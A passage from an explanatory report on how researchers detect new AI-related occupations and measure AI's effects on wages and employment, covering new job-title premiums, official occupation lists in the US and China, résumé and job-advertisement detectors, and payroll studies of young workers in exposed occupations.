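Most of the raw difference is because new titles are more common in occupations that already pay well. With every control included, the premium for someone earning $50,000 is about $900 a year. The 1950 premium is also much smaller with controls, at 1.4 log points compared with 9.0 without them.

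Autor and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to identify which new titles were linked to technology. Its labels matched human judgment in 95 of the 100 cases checked. The model linked 55 percent of new titles to technology, but only a third of the people in new work held those titles. Most people in new work were therefore in the group not linked to technology, which had a premium of about 1 percent.

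The full set of controls may remove some of the effect that someone studying AI would want to measure. If AI created a well-paid kind of work that soon had its own occupation code, nearly everyone under that code would be in new work, so the comparison within occupations would miss most of the gain.

The premium is larger for more recent titles. These estimates use all the controls and compare each vintage with work that existed in 1970:

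| Title entered the index | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other new titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

The controls make a particularly large difference to the pay gap for the newest job titles without a link to technology. Before any adjustment, people in those jobs earned about 10 percent less than people in work that existed in 1970. They earned 3 percent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, so new work can be badly paid even when it pays better than comparable jobs.

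### Skill, selection or shortage

The wage premium for new work could exist because the work teaches people something valuable. It could also exist because new jobs attract people who would earn more anywhere, in which case it would not show that the work itself is worth more. Or it could come from a temporary shortage, with employers bidding for the few people who can do the job until others learn it.

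The linked censuses provide some evidence against selection. People in new work in 1950 earned 3.6 log points more than similar workers. When Autor and colleagues also controlled for each person's 1940 earnings, the premium fell only to 3.4. If new work had attracted people who were already earning more, this control should have removed much of the difference. People who had been in new work in 1940 also earned slightly more in 1950, whether or not they were still in it, as we would expect if they had learned something useful. But after the control for earlier pay, this difference was only 0.7 log points and of borderline statistical significance.

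The linking is a weakness because it succeeded for only about 35 percent of workers. It worked much less often for women because it relies on surnames. The linked workers were also not typical, since their premium was nearly twice as large as in the whole 1950 sample when only occupation was controlled for. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, presents the result as evidence of expertise "rather than positive selection". Autor and colleagues are more cautious and write that their models "cannot definitively account for selection", which is the fairer reading. Their controls also leave out hours worked and the employer, so some of the premium could come from longer hours, or from rich companies that pay everyone well and also tend to use new job titles.

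The case for a shortage rests mainly on the smaller pay premium for older titles. But Autor and colleagues did not follow individual titles as they aged, and titles from the 1970s may never have paid well. They reply that the premium falls with age for both technology titles and the rest, and that it would be odd if the newest titles in both groups happened to pay better from the start. This argument is reasonable, though a change in which titles the Bureau chose to add could have affected both groups.

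*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026), which traced thousands of technologies through patents and job advertisements, also supports the idea that scarcity fades. NBER reports that 57 percent of jobs associated with a technology require a degree when it first appears, compared with 34 percent eighty years later. Employers seem to need fewer highly educated people once a technology becomes familiar and routine.

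Skill and shortage are hard to separate as explanations for a pay premium on AI-related titles, because a skill earns extra pay only while it is scarce. Either would mean that employers need something from people that they cannot easily get elsewhere. Selection would not mean this, so researchers need to rule it out before treating the premium as good news.

### New work from wartime factories

Autor and colleagues also tested whether a surge in demand can create new work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large manufacturing plants in some counties. The researchers compared counties that received plants worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. They excluded neighbouring counties and the major manufacturing centres.

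In 1940, before the plants, the share of workers in new work was nearly the same in both groups of counties. By 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. The effect is modest, equal to about 70 more people in new work in a county with 20,000 workers. Some of the additional workers were probably local, because people who already lived in these counties in 1940 were 0.4 points more likely than similar people elsewhere to be in new work ten years later.

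In counties with plants, between 85 and 90 percent of the extra new work was in job titles linked to technology. MIT incorrectly gives this as the share of all new work from 1940 to 1950 that was driven by technology. Across the country, technology titles accounted for 46 percent of the workers in new work in 1950.

The test is good evidence that new work depends partly on what governments and companies choose to pay for. Autor applies this lesson to AI in health care, where more than half of US spending is public. But the wartime plants needed large numbers of workers, so an AI system that a hospital buys to reduce its staff would be a very different kind of investment.

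### Looking for work that AI creates

The title "artificial intelligence specialist" belongs to the 1980–2000 vintage. Someone who took a job with language models in 2023 and wrote "AI specialist" on the form would therefore count as doing work at least two decades old, even though the work under that title has changed almost completely.

The survey answers run to 2023, but the list of job titles they are matched to stops in 2018. The procedure either matches a newer job to the listed title that looks most similar or counts it as existing work. The 18.3 percent figure therefore contains almost no information about generative AI. MIT reports that Autor thinks it is too soon to tell how AI will affect work.

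Matching within occupations causes another problem for very new jobs. The Census Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations* (2022) describes how the Bureau added titles for data science in the 2020 data. Until then, its coders had scattered these workers across many occupations. Searching for new titles one occupation at a time would have found a few data scientists in each, and might have compared them with the wrong titles.

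Autor and colleagues suggest looking for new clusters of similar answers in the write-ins, without waiting for the Bureau to list a title. This could be much faster because the survey collects new answers every year, but the sample size would limit it. They had about 1.7 million usable records a year, or roughly one for every ninety American workers, so a job that 5,000 people do would appear on about 55 forms, probably in several wordings. Changes to the form could also look like changes in work. The Bureau introduced new examples beside the occupation question in 2019, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation*.

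Tax returns might solve the sample size problem. Americans write their occupation on the main federal tax form, but the tax authority does not use the answers for statistics. Hout, Grusky and Martin-Caughey (2025), in *A Large Scale, High Quality U.S. Occupational Database*, describe a project to combine these answers with those from the survey, starting with electronic returns for 2019. The tax answers cover nearly everyone who files, but they are shorter and less consistent than the survey answers. A job that 5,000 people do could appear thousands of times instead of 55, although many of them might write only "analyst".

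### Pay and the power to decide

Even a well-measured premium shows only that someone is willing to pay extra for the work. *How AI Could Help Rebuild the Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make quick decisions that lives depend on, but controllers earn far more because their job takes long training, while most adults could quickly learn to be a crossing guard. Jurors are paid almost nothing, even though they can send a person to prison.

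The same could happen at the invented insurance company. A specialist who adjusts the claims system might earn a large wage premium without being able to reverse a refused claim. The auditors might have full power to overturn the system's decisions but earn no more than they did as claims handlers, if any experienced handler could do the job. If auditing did pay more at first, the wage premium would probably shrink as more people learned the job, even if the auditors kept overturning as many decisions.

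## Recognising AI occupations: official lists and job advertisements

When a government classifies a kind of work as its own occupation, and not just as a job title in the census index, statisticians can publish how many people do it and what they earn. The United States reviews its list of occupations about once a decade, while China has added to its list roughly once a year since 2019. Researchers have also begun to search résumés and job advertisements for occupations that may not be on any official list yet.

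### The American list and its 2028 revision

Federal agencies must use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) when they publish occupational statistics. The current edition dates from 2018 and has 867 detailed occupations, none of them specific to AI, so people who work on AI are counted under broader headings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), for example, projects that the number of data scientists will grow by 33.5 percent, or 82,500 jobs, over the decade. The projection doesn't distinguish data scientists who will build AI systems from those who will analyse sales data.

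Anyone can propose a new occupation, but the Office of Management and Budget makes the final decision, on the advice of a committee of federal agencies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, the committee considers whether the work differs enough from the work in existing occupations, and whether the Bureau or the Census Bureau could collect and report data on it. It also tries to keep new figures comparable with old ones. It gives no weight to the number of supportive comments or the perceived importance of the workers.

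An occupation does not need a minimum number of workers to be listed. A small occupation concentrated in one industry may be easier to pick up in surveys than a larger one scattered across the economy. AI work could therefore stay off the list for a long time. If 20,000 people supervise AI systems, but each works for a different employer and describes the job differently, the committee could reasonably conclude that no survey would find them.

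The committee has been slow to address any subject, including AI. The Office of Management and Budget opened the revision on June 12, 2024, with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, inviting proposals for any new occupation. It took comments until August 12. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* mentions two groups that the notice singled out, care workers and public safety telecommunicators (who answer emergency calls), but no AI occupation.

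A second notice is supposed to present the committee's recommendations for public comment. In September 2025, the committee was still reviewing comments on the first notice, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update*. The Bureau's schedule listed the second notice's date only as "TBD". That notice does not appear to have come out since, so there are no official recommendations on AI occupations to assess. The final list is due in 2027, and agencies will start using it in 2028.

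After the 2028 edition, the Office of Management and Budget intends to consider revisions every ten years, so an AI occupation left out of that edition might have to wait until 2038.

### China's additions

On September 9, 2026, China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and other departments recognised 11 new occupations and 23 new specialties within existing ones. Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026) reports a total of 121 new occupations in eight batches since 2019. The latest batch includes AI agent developers, who build AI systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, and technicians for AI-controlled robots. New entries on the list are not always new work, since the batch also includes incense-making artisans, and people have made incense for thousands of years.

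The American list had a net gain of only 27 detailed occupations in its 2018 revision, eight years after the previous one. That figure subtracts occupations that the committee merged or removed, while the Chinese figure counts only additions. The two countries may also divide work more or less finely, so the difference between the figures doesn't show that work is changing several times faster in China.

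The Chinese reports disagree about what counts as a new occupation. China Daily's *China's latest job classification update highlights digital and green professions* (2026) includes low-altitude logistics operators among the new professions, but Xinhua describes them as a specialty within an existing occupation. China Daily also puts nearly three-quarters of the 11 new occupations in the digital and green groups. The correct share is seven out of 11, and China Daily seems to have counted microgrid administrators twice because they belong to both groups.

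### Counting work and promoting it

China's ministry wants its recognition of new occupations to change the labour market as well as describe it. The ministry plans to write national standards for these occupations, which will guide vocational courses, training and skills assessment. An official told Xinhua that China has a large shortage of workers with digital skills and that recognising the occupations would encourage training.

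This makes the Chinese list difficult to use as evidence. If colleges opened courses for AI agent developers because the occupation is now official, and graduates then looked for jobs under that title, the number of AI agent developers would rise partly because the government had listed them. Xinhua doesn't report how many people already do any of the 11 jobs, so readers can't tell from the announcement how much of the growth would have happened anyway. Researchers could estimate the effect of listing by comparing hiring in a newly listed occupation with hiring in a similar unlisted one, before and after the announcement.

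The American rules are almost the reverse, because the SOC exists only for statistics and the committee must ignore other users' needs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications*, for instance, argues that new codes would create clearer career paths and help agencies direct their investments. The committee cannot count those benefits in favour of a new code, although it might still qualify on statistical grounds.

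A new entry in the American list of occupations is therefore good evidence that a distinct kind of work exists on a scale that surveys can capture, but the lack of an entry is weak evidence that it does not. China may list an occupation much earlier, and a new entry there shows that officials expect the work to grow or want it to.

### Shared words and shared backgrounds in résumés

Nordfors (2026), in *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, tried to detect occupations without using job titles. He works for BOLD, a company that provides online résumé-writing tools, and used 8.2 million American résumés from August 2022 to January 2026. He proposes that an occupation has a shared vocabulary and a group of similar people, and that the two reinforce each other. Web developers, for example, write "react", "javascript" and "css" on their résumés, and they also tend to resemble one another in their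 other skills.

His method has six steps:

1. He kept résumés that contained at least one of 34 AI or computing keywords, sampled 15,000 for each half-year, and counted how often each of 364 terms appeared in them.
2. Software sorted the terms and the résumés into groups.
3. He checked whether each pair of terms appeared together more often than chance would produce. To find out what chance would produce, he shuffled each term among the résumés 200 times, which kept the term equally common but broke its links with other terms.
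4. He divided the share of linked pairs within a group of terms by the share among all 364. A ratio above 1 means that the group's terms belong together.
5. He repeated the test on pairs of résumés, to see whether the people in a group resembled one another.
6. For AI, he deleted the terms that define the group and tested the people again.

The 22 main AI terms, for example, form 231 pairs. In the second half of 2025, 199 of these pairs (86 percent) were linked, compared with 41 percent of pairs among all terms, a ratio of about 2.1.

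These are his results for four groups in that half-year, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. DevOps is the work of releasing software and keeping it running.

| Group | Ratio for terms | Ratio for people |
|---|---|---|
| Web development | 2.21 | 1.12 (1.03–1.21) |
| DevOps | 2.29 | 1.06 (0.94–1.18) |
| Business intelligence | 2.00 | 0.97 (0.90–1.03) |
| AI | 2.09 | 0.94 (0.88–1.00) |

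Web development has both its own vocabulary and a distinct group of people. Data engineering is a common job title, but it never formed its own vocabulary, and its terms were grouped with business intelligence. AI has a vocabulary but no distinct group of people.

Nordfors then tracked AI over time. The "specialists" in the next table are people whose résumés contain technical terms such as "langchain", a tool for building software on language models.

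| Half-year | AI terms | People who mention AI | The same people, AI terms deleted | Specialists, AI terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 2.08 | 1.76 |
| Early 2023 | 1.05 | 2.69 | 1.04 | 2.31 |
| Late 2023 | 1.36 | 2.79 | 0.89 | 1.74 |
| Early 2024 | 2.07 | 2.96 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Late 2025 | 2.08 | 3.12 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In late 2022, people who mentioned AI on their résumés had similar backgrounds, even when their AI terms were excluded. Then ChatGPT became popular, and marketers, project managers and business analysts added AI to their résumés. From 2023 on, people who mentioned AI had little in common except a few general words such as "ai" and "chatgpt". The specialists stayed similar for longer, but as their number in the samples grew from 229 to 1,686, their backgrounds also became more varied. By the time the vocabulary of AI had settled in early 2024,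 most people using those words already belonged to other occupations.

In his abstract, Nordfors concludes from this evidence that AI is a diffusing technology and "not an emerging occupation", but in his discussion he calls it a "potential emerging occupation". He bases the second description on the vocabulary, which remains cohesive even without the word "ai", and on the possibility that a narrower group of technical workers is forming. He tested for such a group and got a ratio of 1.04, which is too close to 1 to be conclusive with his sample. "Potential" is therefore fair only in the sense that he hasn't ruled out an emerging occupation.

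The test for people is also less reliable than the verdicts suggest. Of the seven groups the software found, only web development clearly passed. The result for DevOps, a well-established kind of work, was inconclusive. Nordfors doesn't report the deletion test for web developers, so we don't know how an established occupation would do on the test that AI failed. He also interprets that test inconsistently. His theory treats a group as an occupation if it no longer holds together without its vocabulary, but when he applies the method, he treats it as one if it still does. The second reading makes more sense, because people selected for using certain words will always look alike until someone removes those words.

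He calls the method "zero-assumption", but he chose the 34 keywords and the 32 terms from which he built the vocabulary, and all of them concern technology. The "AI claims auditors" at the invented insurance company would probably write about claims, appeals and regulations, so the method would miss them even if thousands of insurers employed them.

### Job advertisements that fit no group

In *Noise Is Signal*, Rawat (2026) looked instead at what employers ask for, collecting 84,988 English-language job advertisements from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. Software compared the descriptions by meaning, much as Autor and colleagues had compared patents, and grouped similar advertisements into clusters of at least 30. Between 13 and 16 percent of the advertisements in each quarter fitted no cluster. Researchers usually discard these as noise, but Rawat thought some might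 describe jobs too new to appear in many advertisements.

He searched the leftovers for smaller groups, of five or more advertisements, and found 412 across the eight quarters. Of these, 87 later became stable clusters. To predict which ones would, he gave each group an Emerging Occupation Score, the average of six measures that run from 0 to 1:

- how similar the group's advertisements are to one another
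- how many of them mention skills that are rare in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations
- how far the group is from the nearest established cluster
- whether O\*NET lacks a matching occupation
- how fast the number of advertisements is growing
- how far different job sites agree on the skills required

These were the top five candidates in the third quarter of 2024:

| Candidate | Advertisements | Score | By early 2025 |
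|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | 118 | 0.824 | Stable cluster |
| AI safety researcher | 87 | 0.777 | Stable cluster |
| Foundation model engineer | 94 | 0.775 | Stable cluster |
| Agent systems engineer | 63 | 0.763 | Stable cluster |
| LLM operations | 51 | 0.625 | Part of an existing cluster |

Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, and LLM stands for "large language model". None of the five has its own occupation in O\*NET. A search there for "prompt engineer" in June 2026 returned aerospace engineers, civil engineers and entertainers.

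All four candidates became clusters, which is encouraging because only about a fifth of all the groups did. But the four had only 362 advertisements in total, about 2 percent of that quarter's advertisements. They also all came out of the same boom in language models, so they are closer to one success than to four independent ones.

Across all the groups, Rawat reports an F1 score of 0.74 for predicting clusters two quarters ahead. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1. The best alternative method he tried scored 0.58. Measures of how unusual an advertisement is did little or no better than chance. Several unusual advertisements that resemble each other are more informative than a single one, which usually means little.

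The 0.74 figure needs more support than Rawat gives it. He tested the predictions on groups from the second and third quarters of 2024, so their outcomes would fall in the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025. The data collection he describes ends before then. The four successes also need more support, because he doesn't describe the advertisements that formed the later clusters.

Rawat says new jobs start out as noise because they have too few advertisements to form a cluster of 30, yet all five of his top candidates already had more than 50. Some of the apparent growth may also come from changes in the data. In the third quarter of 2024, he added more job sites, and the total number of advertisements rose by 41 percent. In that quarter, the score for agent systems engineers jumped from 0.61 to 0.763, the sharpest rise he has seen.

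Rawat also checked his method on three jobs he considers established. DevOps, data engineering and MLOps (running machine-learning systems) each scored above 0.75 two or three quarters before forming a stable cluster. The method flagged DevOps as emerging in the second quarter of 2023, but in Nordfors' résumés every pair of DevOps terms was already linked in late 2022. The flag therefore looks more like a false alarm about an old job than an early warning.

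The two studies also disagree about data engineering. Rawat treats it as an established role, and Nordfors finds no such occupation. Both could be right about their own material, because employers may advertise for a recognisable set of skills and then fill the job with people from several different occupations. The same could be true of prompt engineers.

### How many people work in AI roles

Advertisements show what employers want, so it would also be useful to count the people in AI roles. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites a LinkedIn report that counts 1.3 million new roles worldwide, such as AI engineer, and another 600,000 jobs in data centres. LinkedIn probably relied on the titles that members give themselves, in which case a software developer who took the title "AI engineer" while staying in the same job would count as a new role.

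Revelio Labs, an American company that analyses employment records and online profiles, reports in *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) that AI and data centre technician roles have had some of the fastest growth since 2023 in people arriving from other careers. Many of the newcomers to AI roles had worked in research, data analysis or engineering, where openings have declined. This fits the finding by Autor and colleagues that new work tends to go to people who are already well placed to get it.

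Fast growth in the number of people entering these roles doesn't show how many people now hold them, because growth can start from a very small number and some people also leave. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) measures headcount, but for whole firms that have adopted AI. The count for a bank that uses AI would include its cashiers and lawyers as well as its AI engineers.

### False alarms

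About 19 percent of the high-scoring groups in Rawat's study never became stable clusters. In a separate check, human reviewers assessed 120 groups and judged 77 percent of those scoring above 0.75 to be coherent new occupations. At that threshold, the method missed about a third of the groups the reviewers accepted.

Some false alarms come from a single employer's choice of title. "AI solutions architect" scored 0.78 in 2023, but almost all the advertisements came from one large cloud computing company. Rawat had included agreement between job sites partly to catch such cases, but the five groups of this kind that he found scored about as well on agreement as the real candidates. This is unsurprising because one company can post similar advertisements on several sites. He now warns reviewers when one employer dominates a group.

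Fashionable terms can lead a detector to mistake existing work for a new occupation, even when many employers use them. The Daily Herald reports that companies including Walmart, Salesforce and KPMG are creating new jobs around AI, some of which are versions of older roles with extra responsibilities. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that some of the new titles are "probably cul-de-sacs". Rawat found two groups whose advertisements were full of recent AI terms but described the same duties as existing machine-learning jobs. His score is vulnerable to this because new terms raise its measure of rare skills, and O\*NET lacks a close match for almost all new computing titles.

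Other jobs are real but short-lived. Advertisements for "AI content moderator" surged and then collapsed within two quarters. Rawat uses the growth measure to screen out such surges, but the formula can reward them. It takes the average over successive quarters of

(*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ) ÷ (*V*ₜ + 1),

where *V*ₜ is the number of advertisements in quarter *t*, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A group that grows steadily from 9 advertisements to 14 and then 20 scores 0.45. One that leaps from 9 to 29 and then falls to 5 scores at least 0.6, although it ends up smaller than it began.

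Job advertisements also include positions that companies never intend to fill. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that put these at between 18 and 22 percent of online listings. If they were spread evenly over all kinds of work, they would have little effect on a detector that compares one group with another. They would matter much more if companies advertised AI jobs mainly to impress investors or collect résumés. Removing a fifth of the 63 advertisements for agent systems engineers would leave about 50, but nobody knows whether that share applies to AI jobs.

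Résumés avoid the problem of unfilled jobs because a person has to write each one, but their wording also follows fashion. Nordfors found that "chatgpt" often appeared alongside management phrases such as "spearheaded" and "engagement", while engineers named specific tools. His finding that AI's vocabulary formed in a single month, January 2024, should be read with caution, because links among all 364 terms also became more common that month, rising from 16.5 to 22.1 percent of pairs, and he does not examine whether BOLD's software had started to suggest new phrases to its users. However, links among the main AI terms more than doubled, from 39 to 89.

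### Testing a detector against later lists

The 2028 revision of the SOC would allow a proper test. Before the committee publishes its recommendations, researchers could release a dated list of the occupations they expect to be included, with a probability for each, and the groups they expect to fade. Once the final list came out, anyone could count the correct predictions, the false alarms and the new occupations the detector missed. The dates would show how much warning it had given. China's next few batches would provide additional cases sooner.

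Researchers could get a first answer without waiting by running a detector on job advertisements from before the 2018 revision, which made its largest changes in computing and health care. The detector would need language software trained only on text from before that revision, because later text contains information about which jobs became common and would make the detector look better than it is.

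However, an official list is an imperfect standard for judging a detector. The American committee could leave out a real occupation because surveys can't capture it, and a detector that found it would appear to be wrong. China's list could match a detector's results because officials had read the same advertisements, or because official recognition created the jobs.

It would help to check whether people actually hold the jobs. Write-ins on census forms could show this, as could the wage records that employers send to state governments. Beech reports that a growing number of states now collect job titles in those records. A candidate occupation would pass a demanding test if, two years after a detector flagged it, several thousand people at many different employers held the job and their duties differed from those of their previous occupations.

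## Payroll records and the search for displaced workers

A new occupation can take years to appear on an official list of occupations, but a payroll company's records show within weeks when an employer stops hiring. Economists who want early evidence about AI have therefore mostly looked for job losses. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then check whether employment has grown more slowly in the highest-ranked occupations than in the lowest-ranked ones.

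### How researchers score exposure

Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist with. The score that appears most often in this research comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They had people and the language model GPT-4 rate the work that O\*NET lists for each occupation. Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, describes the test as whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half. The main version of the score, β, gives half weight to tasks that would also need extra software built around the model:

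β = (*D* + 0.5 × *S*) ÷ *T*,

where *D* is the number of tasks the model could speed up directly, *S* the number that would need the extra software, and *T* the number of all tasks. If an invented occupation has 20 tasks, with 8 in the direct group and 6 in the software group, β is (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 0.55.

A high β doesn't mean employers will want fewer people. If a task takes half as long, a firm needs half the hours on it for the same output, but if the firm lowers its price, it might attract enough extra customers to keep everyone busy.

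Other scores are based on how people use AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the share of Claude conversations that concern each occupation's tasks. It also separates conversations in which people hand over a whole task from those in which they work on it with the model.

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ranking, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the Bureau combined three estimates of AI's capabilities with two records of its use, one from Claude and one from Microsoft Copilot. It sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure, and put 206 in the top category. The categories are relative, so an occupation can be rated "very high" even if AI could do little of its work, as long as AI could do even less of the work in most others.

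The Bureau warns against reading the categories as forecasts. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top category, but the Bureau expects customer service representative jobs to fall by 5 percent, or 141,800 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4 percent.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known search for displacement, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and divided occupations into five groups by β. They measured changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

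By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were now 89. There would have been 110 if exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, so the shortfall is

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19,

or 19 percent. About half of the gap is growth in less exposed jobs, so "19 percent of entry-level jobs have disappeared" would be a misreading. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

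The 19 percent isn't directly comparable with the 16 percent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) reported in their November 2025 version. The 16 percent came from a regression that removed shocks affecting a whole firm, while the 19 percent comes from the simple comparison above. On that comparison, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The regression results still point in the same direction, but they changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved their data processing, so the much-quoted 16 percent is less secure than it looked.

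Firms reduced the number of young workers they employ mainly by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. A count of layoffs would therefore miss most of the change.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates these figures every month. Its breakdown by sex suggests that the gap between the two extreme groups has recently been growing more slowly. These are annual rates of change in employment at ages 22 to 25:

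| | Since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

For women, the gap in growth rates between exposed and least exposed jobs has averaged 5.8 percentage points since 2022 but was only 1.8 in the past year. For men, the corresponding figures were 5.2 and 4.2. Exposed jobs are shrinking faster than before, but the least exposed jobs have weakened too, which looks more like a poor job market for young people in general. The least exposed fifth had only 6.4 percent of the sample's workers in 2022, so its growth rate may be erratic.

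Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the Claude data provides their most direct evidence about how AI could be responsible. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, meaning that users hand over the task, had about 10 percent lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was under 4 percent at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated with about 2 percent higher growth at ages 41 to 49.

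One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing juniors, but Anthropic recorded the conversations in 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline. Some firms may have cut junior hiring for other reasons and then used AI to cover the work.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, responded to the first version of the study almost immediately. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting for characteristics of each occupation. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows by how many percentage points employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

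| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates make little difference, but the test is weaker than the table suggests. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software or finance. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked, which is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

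Technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but leaving out those firms, or all computer occupations, changes the results little. Across exposed occupations, however, employment of young people rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had cancelled that rise by late 2022, when it should have stopped if firms were only correcting their over-hiring, but it continued for another 17 points.

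Some of those 17 points probably have nothing to do with AI either. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier decline mostly to other causes. The 19 percent shortfall is measured from November 2022, so it includes that earlier decline. Unemployment claims also show that the risk of losing work in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

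Offshoring is harder to rule out because the payroll records don't show when a firm sends work abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked instead at jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and again found slower employment growth for young people in the jobs more exposed to AI. But the classification they used also puts bookkeeping clerks in this group, and firms have outsourced bookkeeping for decades.

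The evidence conflicts on whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found that it accounts for much of the link. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records, exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, so the different data may explain the disagreement.

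Education is the most serious problem. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts the gap by half or more, and in the sample that starts in 2021 the remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. But AI may be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. A regression can't easily separate these explanations because education and AI exposure overlap so much. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates.

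Splitting the occupations by their share of workers with degrees helps a little. Where more than 70 percent have degrees, young people's employment fell with only small differences by exposure, which suggests a problem common to graduate jobs. Where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which weak demand for graduates can't explain. This pattern extended to workers up to age 30.

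The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), an American research organisation, notes in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen for young people without degrees as well as for graduates, and concludes that AI is probably not the main cause. That would follow if AI threatened only graduate work, but jobs that often don't require a degree, such as receptionist and bank teller, are exposed too.

### National data and the Danish study

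The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations, so its figures don't describe the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the sample with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records and 2.2 in the survey, where the margin of error included zero.

In professional, information and financial services, the most exposed young workers did worse than the least exposed by similar amounts in the two sources, 23.1 and 21.3 points. The sources disagree about education, health and public administration, where the most exposed did worse by 7.4 points in the ADP records but better by 24.5 points in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of this disagreement. There is therefore fairly good evidence of a decline for the most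 exposed young workers in office industries, but little basis for applying the 19 percent figure to all young Americans.

Unemployment figures show even less evidence of displacement. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They compared recent graduates with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree, before and after AI came into wide use. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

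The household survey contradicts the payroll evidence less directly than it seems to. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead is still employed, and would appear in the ADP records only as one fewer person in an exposed occupation. The survey is also small, so it could miss a moderate change, but it does make a large rise in graduate unemployment unlikely, at least up to last summer.

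In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked workers whether they used AI instead of relying on exposure scores. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average changes of more than about 2 percent.

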